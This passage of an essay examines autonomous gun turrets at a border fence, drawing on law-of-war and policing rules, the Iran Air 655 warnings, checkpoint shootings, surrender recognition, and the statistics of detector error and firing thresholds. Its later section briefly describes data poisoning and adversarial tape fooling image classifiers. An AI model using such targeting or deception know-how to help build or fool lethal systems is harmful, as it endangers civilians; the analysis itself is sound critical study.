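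Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an army cannot defend a shot just by pointing out that its system detected no surrender. If a guard with binoculars would have seen the raised hands, the army's choice of a worse sensor is a poor excuse. The article also protects people incapacitated by wounds, who do not have to signal anything. Some of them are too badly hurt to raise their hands, so the absence of a surrender signal is not a sufficient condition for a turret to fire.

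The law of war contains one rule that resembles a sentry's challenge. Under the Third Geneva Convention, guards may use weapons against escaping prisoners of war only as an extreme measure and only after appropriate warnings. Even under this rule, a prisoner's failure to stop does not by itself justify shooting.

### Why a border post may fall under policing rules

Many border fences are outside war zones, and the people who approach them are mostly migrants, smugglers, shepherds and people who are lost. Where there is no armed conflict, human rights law, including its rules on how police may use force, applies instead of the law of war. In *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, Maya Brehm argued that lawyers had assessed autonomous weapons mainly under the law of war and had neglected human rights law.

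The policing rules are much stricter. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning that they intend to shoot, "with sufficient time for the warning to be observed". Officers may skip the warning if it would put them or others at undue risk, or would clearly be pointless. A separate principle allows intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

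The warnings and the decision window last 45 seconds in all. That gives a person walking toward the turret at 1.4 meters a second ample time to stop, so the sequence may satisfy the rule on timing. But when the window ends, the person is still nearly 340 meters from the fence. At that distance, and with no weapon in sight, they aren't an imminent threat to anyone's life. Police could not lawfully shoot the person for walking on, even if the person had understood every warning.

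Brehm argues that force used for law enforcement needs a justification specific to the person it is used against, which requires people to stay involved while the force is being used. A rule that a commander sets in advance for a category of people can't supply that justification. This is a more serious problem for the advance-judgment view at a peacetime border than at a front line.

East Germany fitted part of its border fence with devices that fired automatically when somebody touched a wire, and courts in reunified Germany later convicted senior officials over the deaths of people who had tried to cross. The European Court of Human Rights upheld those convictions in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) and condemned the use of mines and automatic-fire systems because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect". The East German devices had no camera and gave no warning, so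 the judgment doesn't settle the case of a turret that has a camera and gives warnings. It does show that a state can't justify automatic killing by its wish to seal its border.

An army could argue that its fence is part of a front line, where the law of war would govern attacks on enemy fighters. Lawyers disagree about how far the policing rules still apply to civilians there, but few would accept that a smuggler becomes a lawful target by ignoring a loudspeaker warning.

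### Nine warnings to Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, killing 290 people.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives the wording of most of the radio warnings. The warnings went out on two frequencies, one for military aircraft in distress and one for civil aircraft.

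| Time (GMT) | Frequency | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:49 | Military | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" | State your intentions |
| 06:50 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft" | Remain clear |
| 06:51 | Military | "Iranian fighter" | Turn west |
| 06:51 | Civil | "Unidentified aircraft" | Turn west |
| 06:52 | Military | "Iran aircraft fighter" | Turn west |
| 06:52 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft" | None recorded |
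| 06:52 | Military | "Iranian F-14" | Turn west |
| 06:53 | Civil, from USS Sides | The aircraft with transponder code 6760 | None recorded |
| 06:54 | Military | An aircraft on the Airbus's course | None recorded |

The five warnings sent on a military frequency were useless because the Airbus had no equipment to receive them, according to a finding by investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, that UPI (1988) reported. The investigators counted seven such warnings rather than five, but the difference doesn't matter if the aircraft could not receive any of them.

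The crew could have heard the other four warnings, and knew their airline required them to monitor the civil frequency. ICAO thought they either weren't listening in the first minutes of the flight or didn't realize the warnings were meant for them. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with takeoff and the climb and had to talk to two control centers. The Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, an accident record, says it remains uncertain whether the crew could have quickly recognized that the challenges referred to their flight.

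The official explanations are thus that the crew did not hear or did not understand the warnings. The harshest judgment came from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who blamed Iran for the disaster and called the crew's failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent". Even if the crew was negligent, that would not show hostile intent.

Fogarty concluded that the Navy's warnings were ambiguous because they did not clearly identify which aircraft the ship was calling. Most described a course and speed. Only USS Sides, another American warship nearby, used the transponder code, which the aircraft's crew would have had good reason to recognize because the control tower had told them to set it. That warning came within about a minute of the launch. Fogarty recommended a standard warning that started with the code, but General George Crist, who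 headed US forces in the region, rejected the wording because he considered another revised warning adequate.

It is not clear that silence made an attack more likely, since military aircraft in the Gulf often heeded radio warnings. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that two Iranian aircraft turned away after USS Halsey warned them the day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner. During the battle, the Vincennes challenged an Iranian military patrol plane on both frequencies. Its crew answered, unlike the airliner's, saying they were on a search mission and would stay away.

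Some evidence did link ignored warnings to hostile intent. In April 1988, during a day of fighting, an Iranian F-4 kept approaching USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings, and the ship fired on it. But American crews had almost no basis for judging whether an airliner would answer a warning. In the month before USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, US ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

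Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On June 8, a British Airways crew acknowledged a challenge from USS Halyburton and turned as instructed, which led to a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Air traffic controllers in Dubai protested, and the American embassy apologized. A pilot who hesitates over such an order may be worried about hitting another aircraft.

Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes decided to fire partly because the warnings went unanswered, but he also relied on the mistaken F-14 identification and on false reports that the aircraft was descending. The captain of USS Sides faced the same silence and judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no radar signals that suggested an attack. Each captain interpreted the silence in light of what he already believed about the aircraft.

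Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, nearly 15 times the decision window at the fence. More time would have meant more warnings on the same two frequencies. Fogarty noted that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away. The same is true of a person warned by the turret, though its designers could test whether the loudspeaker is audible at 400 meters in a strong wind.

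### Drivers who did not stop at checkpoints

Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan used a similar sequence, which they called escalation of force, at checkpoints and from convoys. It could begin with signs, lights or shouts, move on to warning shots, and end with shots at the vehicle or its driver. The soldiers took each step as the car got closer rather than on a timer, so the driver of a faster car had less time to respond.

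Soldiers might signal to a car 100 meters away, intending to shoot if it reaches them. At 60 kilometers an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 45 meters to stop. That leaves 3.3 seconds to notice the signal and work out what it means. At 80 kilometers an hour, the driver has only 1.4 seconds. An attentive driver may manage this in daylight, but a tired driver dazzled by a spotlight at night may not.

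A panicked driver who hears gunfire in the dark may speed up to escape it, which is sensible if the shots come from robbers. But to soldiers who have just fired a warning shot, the accelerating car looks like a car bomb.

Oppel (2010) reported in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* that American and NATO troops at checkpoints and in convoys killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 between the summer of 2009 and March 2010. Military officials in Kabul said that none of the victims had proved to be a danger to the troops.

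General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded those forces, said the same when a soldier raised the problem at an online town hall, according to Talking Points Memo's *We’ve Shot ‘An Amazing Number Of People’ Who Were Not Threats*. He knew of no case in more than nine months in which troops had hurt someone in such an incident and then found a suicide bomb or weapons in the vehicle. Talking Points Memo's *Candor* quotes him more fully, including his remark that in many cases there were families inside. He was not criticizing the soldiers, who had to decide very quickly in unclear and dangerous situations.

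None of the 110 people shot was found to be a threat. Some may have been in the same car, so there may have been fewer than 110 incidents. If there were 50, and soldiers found no attacker in any of them, the true share of such incidents that involve an attacker is probably below 6 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). The figures are credible because the army had good reason to report any bomb it found.

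The count shows that driving on despite the warnings was a very poor sign of an attack. It doesn't show that the warnings were useless. It leaves out bombers who turned back when they saw the checkpoint, bombers who got through, and the many drivers who stopped and went home unharmed. Commanders had already tightened the rules by then, and the shootings continued.

The toll was higher in Iraq, where the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted about 680 civilians killed in escalation-of-force incidents from 2004 to 2009, using US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The count covers only civilians, so it can't be used to work out what share of all those shot were attackers. The logs are also based on reports by the units that did the shooting, which may have recorded some civilians as insurgents or missed them.

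In March 2005, US soldiers at a temporary checkpoint on the road to Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. They killed Nicola Calipari, the Italian intelligence officer who had secured her release. American investigators concluded that the soldiers had used lights and warning shots, that the car had not slowed down, and that the soldiers had followed their rules. Italian investigators blamed the lack of proper signs and the soldiers' stress and inexperience. The two sides could not agree on what warning the driver had received, but neither suggested that an allied intelligence officer was attacking the checkpoint.

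The operator of a remote turret, unlike a soldier at a checkpoint, won't die from misjudging a person's intent, and can usually wait for better evidence than a failure to obey a warning.

### Why surrender is hard for a machine to recognize

A system can also make the opposite mistake and fail to detect that a person has obeyed. Sparrow's title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which a police robot orders a man to drop his gun, counts down from 20 seconds and shoots him after he has dropped it. Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can reliably distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and asks whether they could also detect when a military target has surrendered.

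His first reason for doubt is about perception. A weapon might identify a soldier by finding a warm, human-sized shape within half a meter of a radar reflection typical of a gun. To detect a surrender, it also has to recognize what the person is doing, such as leaving cover, dropping the weapon or raising both hands, perhaps through smoke and in bad light.

His second reason is that the signs of surrender vary by place and by type of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret backward, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Infantry have no single signal, and the two sides may not share conventions. Recognizing surrender therefore means recognizing intentions, and Sparrow distinguishes three. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so plain that failing to see it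 would be negligent or unreasonable. If the person sincerely wants to stop fighting, giving the signal immediately changes their status from lawful target to protected person, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise.

A surrender signal may also be false. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime known as perfidy, and soldiers may sometimes fire on people whose surrender they have good reason to think is fake. If a weapon always accepted the signal, fighters could raise their hands until it moved on and then pick up their guns again, but a weapon that sometimes rejects the signal may kill people who mean it. If a unit faked one surrender, the weapon would have to classify that unit's second surrender as sincere or fake.

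### A short leash and a long one

Sparrow argues that the problem grows with the time between a weapon's release and its impact. He describes an autonomous weapon as being on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after release, at one of a few targets already under observation. The person launching it can first check that nobody is surrendering. A heavyweight torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and if its target surrendered in that time, Sparrow would call the sinking a tragedy but not a crime.

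A weapon on a "long leash" roams or waits for a long period and picks targets that nobody had singled out at launch. Suppose one enemy unit a day surrenders within the weapon's reach, and friendly troops take two hours to collect it. The chance of a new surrender during a 40-minute torpedo run is about 3 percent. A weapon that loiters there for a week would expose about seven surrendered units to danger, each for two hours. Sparrow notes that the danger does not keep rising in proportion to time, because prisoners leave the battlefield. But if no troops are nearby to collect them, surrendered units stay exposed for as long as the weapon is active.

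The time between the last human judgment and the impact of a shot from the turret at the fence depends on how the turret is controlled. If an operator approves each shot, they can look for raised hands until almost the moment of impact, because a bullet covers 400 meters in well under a second. An automatic turret that a commander switches on at dusk may kill someone ten hours later, so the delay can be long even for a weapon that never moves. If the turret fires unless an operator vetoes the shot, the delay is only as short as the operator's attention allows.

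Sparrow sees two difficulties with the view that a commander can accept responsibility for a small risk of killing someone who has surrendered, as with any other weapon. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person about to die. If so, an estimate made before launch that surrenders are rare doesn't discharge it, because nobody has checked whether this person has surrendered. Second, using a weapon that cannot detect surrender may come close to ordering that there be no survivors, even if its owners would gladly have spared those who gave up. This second point depends on whether the law requires armies to safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately. Sparrow leaves the matter open and admits to being "conflicted" about long-leash weapons.

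### Can better machines answer Sparrow?

Human soldiers also miss surrenders, and some don't bother to look. The roboticist Ronald Arkin would therefore accept a machine once it does as well as real soldiers in the field. Sparrow sets out two stricter standards: the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. If actual soldiers shot five of every 100 people who tried to surrender, and careful soldiers would have shot one, a machine that shot three would meet Arkin's standard but neither of Sparrow's. Using it would save two of every 100 people who tried to surrender, which is a serious argument for it, but the people it shot would have received less care than a conscientious soldier owed them.

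Part of Sparrow's argument is out of date. In 2015 he wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognize objects in real time across many settings. Software that tracks the position of a person's arms and legs in video has since become cheap and common, so detecting raised hands in a clear picture is no longer the main difficulty. The main difficulties that remain are smoke, distance, injury, unfamiliar signals, and deciding whether the person really means to surrender.

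Sparrow also considers four ways round the problem:

- A human could approve every attack. This would work, but at the cost of the speed and independence from communications that armies want from autonomy.
- Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons. Regular armies might manage this for vehicles and ships, but militias would not, and anyone whose beacon broke would lose the ability to surrender.
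- Armies could use the weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to see, such as against submarines or aircraft. Sparrow thinks this the most promising.
- The weapon could attack only unmanned systems, people who are actively firing, or the enemy's weapons instead of the people holding them.

He objects that if the weapon fired only at active shooters, enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting whenever it was near. This would be a serious limit for an army on the attack, but a gun that makes attackers cease fire has protected a guard post. A turret with this rule would also not depend on treating an ignored warning as a sign of hostile intent, although it couldn't stop an attacker who carried a bomb and didn't shoot.

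In the more recent *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do, because they lack an important human capacity to act. This objection would remain even if the recognition problem were perfectly solved. The fence example illustrates what obedience to rules may leave out. An enemy soldier who has heard the warning, has not surrendered and is limping slowly toward the lights may be a lawful target, but a guard could still decide to wait. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have no reason to wait unless someone had instructed it to be more merciful than the law requires.

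### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed systems. In May 2023 Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut, made pleading gestures to a Ukrainian drone overhead. The Wall Street Journal reported that the drone's operators and their commander watched this on a screen and decided to spare him. They dropped a note with instructions to follow the drone, and he followed it across the battlefield to Ukrainian lines.

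In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By the brigade's account, robots carrying explosives attacked a fortified position, and as another robot approached, the soldiers inside held up a piece of cardboard with a message that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian troops.

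In both cases the machine carried the camera and people recognized the surrender. Neither signal would have been easy to program in advance, because Anitin improvised the gestures and the second group relied on someone being able to read a handwritten sign. Ukraine has also published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. These give the two sides something like the shared convention that Sparrow found lacking, and they don't require beacons.

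One side chose to publicize these successes. Nobody has a count of soldiers who tried to surrender to a drone and died because its operator didn't see them, didn't believe them or didn't care. An earlier case shows that human control does not guarantee that a surrender will be accepted. In February 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men were trying to surrender. The crew killed them after a military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, according to a log published by WikiLeaks.

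The lawyer argued that a helicopter crew can't take prisoners. Sparrow denies that this removes the duty to recognize surrender, but the practical problem remains. The Ukrainians solved it by escorting people with drones, which a fixed turret can't do. A person at the fence who stops and raises both hands will eventually lower their arms or take a step if nobody comes. Unless its designers have planned for this, the turret may treat the movement as disobedience and start the warnings again.

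## Can the machine tell who is present, and how sure must it be?

If ignoring a warning reveals so little about a person, the decision to fire must rest mostly on what the turret's sensors can detect. A lawful shot depends on three questions, and detecting a person answers only one of them.

| Question | What can go wrong at the fence |
|---|---|
| Is a person there? | The camera misses someone in fog, or the software takes a goat for a person |
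| Is that person protected? | The person is a shepherd, a medic or a wounded soldier |
| Is anyone else within the weapon's effects? | A second person is lying in the grass behind the first |

On a clear night, a thermal camera can usually show whether a person is there. Whether the law protects that person is harder to determine, because no sensor measures legal status directly. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars, searches for the radar's own emissions. Those emissions define the target, so a match is almost conclusive. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, can compare camera images with features that its software has learned, but these are only proxies for the features that matter in law.

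People are even harder to identify, because they emit no signal that marks them as combatants. A rifle is good evidence that someone is a combatant in a war between uniformed armies, but not where herders also carry rifles. A medic's red cross is about as warm as the armband around it, so a thermal camera may not show it.

People other than the target matter because a heavy machine-gun bullet that misses at 400 meters can fly on for several kilometers. The law allows some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the harm against the advantage until the particular target is known, since the harm depends on who is near it. If the weapon chooses its target after activation, that judgment has to wait until then.

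Sari sees three ways to do this. The weapon can send its picture to a human, which takes time. The machine could do the weighing itself, which almost everyone considers beyond current systems. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Breaking off suits a turret, for which holding fire is usually acceptable, but it works only if the turret detects the bystander.

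### Why an empty picture proves little

A search that finds nobody is evidence that nobody is there only to the extent that it would have found someone who was. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a second person is in the line of fire, and the camera would detect that person 60 percent of the time. If it detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to about 4 percent (0.10 × 0.40 divided by 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90). If the only place a second person could be is a ditch that the camera cannot see into, the chance stays at 10 percent, but the operator's screen shows the same "no civilian detected" message.

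This makes "no protected person detected" a bad firing condition, because a system with a worse camera would meet it more often, and one with a covered camera would always meet it. A safer condition would require positive evidence that the target is lawful, along with a clear view of everything the bullets might reach. That would also fit the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

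Zooming in shows a person in more detail but covers less ground. At 400 meters, a camera with a 10-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide covers a strip about 70 meters wide, and an adult appears only about 16 pixels tall. Narrowing the view to 2 degrees makes the same person about 80 pixels tall, which might be enough to distinguish a rifle from a walking stick. But the strip is then only 14 meters wide, and a child standing 10 meters to the side is out of the picture. A turret therefore needs at least two cameras, or has to keep zooming in and out.

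### Checking again until the shot

An assessment of who is present that was right when the warnings began may be wrong 45 seconds later, because the person may have surrendered or been wounded, or a second person may have walked up to help. The ICRC says that attackers must gather and assess information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, during it. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

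According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian military manuals similarly require continued reassessment until the attack, even if the target is on an approved list. The Norwegian manual also requires soldiers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. If the shape at the fence passes behind a shed and a shape comes out the other side, the turret should start again, because it may be a different person.

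The ICRC and Sari disagree about when a human can do this checking for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that people must assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon, because by definition nobody intervenes later. Sari replies that the duty is to verify the specific person or object about to be attacked, so nobody can fully fulfill it before the weapon has found that target.

In Sari's account, verifying a target means gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that these findings apply to the person about to be shot. A commander who decides at dusk that anyone in the cleared strip is a target has done only part of this, and a person or machine at the fence has to do the rest. This weakens the advance-judgment view, though Sari does not conclude that only a human can do the rest.

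Repeating the check is technically easy. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second allows a new check every 0.04 seconds, so there is no reason for a turret to fire based on a classification made at the start of the decision window. But checking more often does not make each check more accurate.

### What a confidence score means

The software produces a confidence score in the same calculation as the classification, not from a record of how often it has been right. Engineers call the scores calibrated if they match that record, for example if the software is right about 90 percent of the time when the score is 0.9.

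To test whether the software's confidence scores match its accuracy, engineers group its past classifications by score and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct.

| Shapes | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of shapes, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. This is the expected calibration error, and here it means the scores are nine percentage points too high on average. Engineers can correct for this, for example by displaying 0.90 when the software produces 0.95, but the correction works only while conditions resemble those of the test.

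Calibrated scores can still be useless. If one in 1,000 people who approach the fence is hostile, software that gives everyone a 0.001 chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish an attacker from a shepherd. A score may also measure the wrong thing. A score of 0.97 for "person" does not show whether the person is an attacker, and an operator with 15 seconds may not notice the difference.

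### How high the threshold should be

Suppose the turret had a reliable estimate, *p*, of the probability that its target is a real attacker. Let *B* be the harm prevented by shooting a real attacker and *C* the harm done by shooting anyone else, and give holding fire a value of zero.

1. The expected benefit of firing is *pB*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*.
2. Firing does more good than harm on average only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.
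3. Rearranging gives *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

*p* must exceed 0.5 if a wrong shot does as much harm as a right shot prevents, and 0.99 if it does 99 times as much. Conversely, engineers who set the threshold at 0.9 have in effect decided that a wrong shot does nine times as much harm as a right shot prevents, whether or not anyone has discussed it.

*B* is easy to overestimate, because it includes only the harm that would happen if the turret held fire now. The guards will usually have other chances to stop an attacker on foot. If firing now instead of later lowers expected guard deaths by 0.02, and a wrong shot kills one person, the threshold is 1/1.02, or about 0.98. For a fast car that may carry a bomb, firing now might save five soldiers. The threshold is then 1/6, so the formula would allow the gun to fire at a driver who is 80 percent likely to be harmless.

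In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects to results like this, arguing that pure balancing would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably civilians and that it ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die. Under Haque's alternative, soldiers may not attack unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, however much is at stake. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises with how bad a mistake would be. Killing someone who poses no immediate threat would, with rare exceptions, require conclusive reasons. If soldiers cannot reach the required certainty, they must hold their fire.

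*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum threshold but defines it by the preponderance of the evidence instead of the soldier's belief. That definition suits a machine better, since software has evidence but no beliefs. Above the minimum, Haque gives extra weight to killing over letting die, which the paper rejects as double-counting. On either account the gun could not fire at the driver, because the evidence suggests the driver is harmless. The formula is therefore best used only to raise the threshold above one half.

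The law does not set a number. Sari collects the standards that different authorities use:

| Authority | How sure attackers must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonably certain |
| Norway | The target is more likely lawful than not |
| United Kingdom | Free of substantial doubt |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

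Many lawyers reject the 1987 standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Schmitt and Schauss argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that a single fixed threshold does not reflect how armed forces choose targets. Sari agrees, and says the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake. Sari's view is close to the formula, with *B* as the advantage and *C* as the harm.

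Governments can also set stricter rules as policy. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) examines a rule President Barack Obama announced in 2013, which required near certainty of no civilian casualties before a drone strike outside declared war zones could be approved. Unlike *p*, that standard covers bystanders as well as the target.

### One attacker in a thousand

A detector with a 1 percent error rate falls far short of a 0.99 threshold if attackers are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 people who approach the fence is hostile, and the detector catches 99 percent of hostile people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Only about 9 percent of the people it flags would then be hostile.

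| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1 | 0.99 |
| Not hostile | 999 | 9.99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.98 |

The probability that a flagged person is hostile is 0.99/10.98, or about 9 percent, so the turret would flag about ten harmless people for every attacker.

An ignored warning doesn't change this much. In the earlier example, disobedience tripled the odds that a person was an attacker. If disobedience is independent of what the detector picks up, about 23 percent of people who are flagged and ignore a warning are attackers.

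The same detector does much better during an assault. If nine out of ten people approaching the fence are attackers, a flagged person is hostile about 99.9 percent of the time. On a test set where half of the people are hostile, the figure is 99 percent. The manufacturer could therefore honestly report a calibrated score of 0.99, even though a person flagged on a quiet night at the fence would be hostile only about 9 percent of the time. An army using the turret would need to estimate how common attackers are, and update that estimate when the assault ended and the shepherds came back.

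To reach 0.99 on a quiet night, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 100,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that it was this accurate, the army would have to observe about 300,000 harmless people without a false alarm. At one fence with ten people a night, that would take 82 years. Collecting the data at a hundred such fences would take ten months, but the result would apply only to people and conditions like those at the fences.

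### Three checks with one flaw

A designer might respond by adding more checks. Suppose the turret fires only if three checks all classify the person as a lawful target, and each check misclassifies 5 percent of protected people. If the checks' errors are independent, all three will misclassify a protected person once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). But if one flaw causes all their errors, this will happen once in 20 cases, and the second and third checks will add no protection.

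Most real systems are somewhere in between. If even one of the five percentage points comes from a shared cause, all three checks fail together about once in 100 cases, which is 80 times as often as if they were independent.

The programs at the fence are likely to share flaws. One might check the person's outline, another their gait and a third whether they are holding a weapon, but all three may use the same thermal camera. A shepherd walking stiffly in the cold with a long stick over one shoulder could mislead all of them. Three programs trained on the same pictures might also make the same mistakes, even if they used different cameras.

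According to Sari, the Danish military manual calls for several types of information about a target, preferably independent ones. A radio call to check whether a patrol is in the area is independent of the camera, unlike a fourth program. In the Reaper case, a fresh check with units on the ground helped save four American soldiers after the whole crew had misread the same video.

Extra checks also make the turret miss more attackers. If three independent checks each correctly identify 95 percent of attackers, only 86 percent will be identified by all three. An army has to decide whether the added safety is worth the missed attackers, and it can't decide sensibly if it has multiplied error rates that are not independent.

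### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

All of these error rates come from tests, and conditions at a real fence may be very different. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured how well publicly available detectors work on military footage they were not trained on. It tested six versions of YOLO and two of DETR, detector families that include models fast enough for live video. The 3,316 frames came from 80 videos, recorded from the ground in Norway and from the air in France, and included snow, rain, and people and vehicles partly hidden by trees.

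The best detector had an average precision of nearly 30 percent. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well it locates the objects, so it is not the percentage of people found. All the detectors did poorly on small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the results from the air but worsened them from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on data from the intended setting is "still crucial".

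A weapon maker would normally do such training, so a purpose-built turret should perform better than the detectors in the study. The project behind the study was set up to collect military footage, so the conclusion supports the project's own purpose. The study left out much larger general-purpose models, which might do better but would be harder to run on a turret. But the test was easier than the task at the fence, because the researchers put tanks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class and all people into a single "person" class. The detectors never had to distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

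The detector that performs best in familiar conditions may not be the best in unfamiliar ones. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software that detects surface landmines, the ranking of the detectors changed when the researchers tested them in unfamiliar conditions. An army that chooses a turret for its border based on trials at its own test range might therefore choose the wrong one.

A turret can tolerate unfamiliar conditions if it declines to classify what it can't recognize, because it can then hold fire. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) gives some evidence that this can work. Its software sorted vehicles into types and gave no answer when its confidence was below a threshold. On 311 images from an unfamiliar source, the share of minivans it declined to classify rose from 2.4 to 25 percent, while mistakes increased little.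 It still did well on three of the four most common types of vehicle. However, the images showed ordinary traffic, and nobody was trying to fool the software.

Designers can also add a separate alarm for unfamiliar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested one on radar images of military vehicles. The alarm flagged most of the computer-generated images as unfamiliar, although the classifier still identified them accurately. It flagged fewer of the real images taken from similar angles, although the classifier did worse on them. The study concludes that the method it tested is not a good guide to where the classifier will fail. Other methods may do better, but a turret's designers would have to show that their alarm goes off when the classifier is wrong, not just when an image is unusual.

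Armies have had the same problem in the field. ARI reports that Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in surveillance imagery, initially had training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans used it to monitor refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was not useful until they added images of Ukraine. People noticed that problem and had time to fix it, but ARI warns that software may instead give a confident wrong answer that neither the operator nor the system can reliably catch in real time.

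### Deception

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. ARI describes two methods. In data poisoning, somebody tampers with the training data so that the software learns to misclassify certain things, such as civilian vehicles. The operator cannot notice this in real time, because the software is working as it was trained to. The other method is to alter an object so that software misreads it. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed-limit sign.

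These examples show that deception is possible, but they don't show how often it would succeed against a particular weapon. The road-sign result comes from civilian software and is several years old. ARI argues that humans should stay involved because they can recognize tricks that software misses. That argument is convincing for the stop sign, which any driver could still read, but less so for a thermal image in which the operator can barely make out a person.

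The ICRC adds that hacking, false signals and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A peacetime trial may therefore underestimate the error rate, even if it uses the same fence and weather conditions in which the weapon will operate.

Deception by attackers also endangers harmless people. Suppose attackers learn to hide their rifles under their coats, and the detector now catches only 20 percent of them instead of 99 percent, while still wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless people. If one person in 1,000 is an attacker, only about 2 percent of the people the turret proposes to shoot are now hostile. The rest are harmless people, such as shepherds carrying sticks.

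### Are machines better than frightened soldiers?

Humans also make many mistakes about whom to shoot, as the checkpoint shootings in Afghanistan showed. According to Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five had killed civilians, in many cases apparently because the coalition had mistaken them for fighters based on flawed or outdated intelligence. Fear was probably not the main cause of those deaths, and a machine that relied on the same intelligence might have made the same mistakes.

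At a checkpoint, though, fear matters a great deal, which gives a machine an advantage. If only the turret is in danger, *B* is little more than the price of the gun, so the threshold for firing should be very high. An army could then set the turret to fire only at people who are already shooting, a rule that Sparrow considered and that an army could hardly ask a soldier to follow. A machine with mediocre recognition might then kill fewer innocent people than a frightened soldier with good eyesight.

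Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the law doesn't impose. The law restricts attacks, and commanders can use a weapon in settings that suit its limitations. Wood says machines can already recognize soldiers who wear uniforms. Where fighters look like civilians, humans and machines often have to wait until somebody takes part in the fighting, and cautious software could treat everyone else as a civilian.

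Wood's main example is an enemy command center that contains mostly soldiers, along with five to ten civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the commander would be obliged to choose the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

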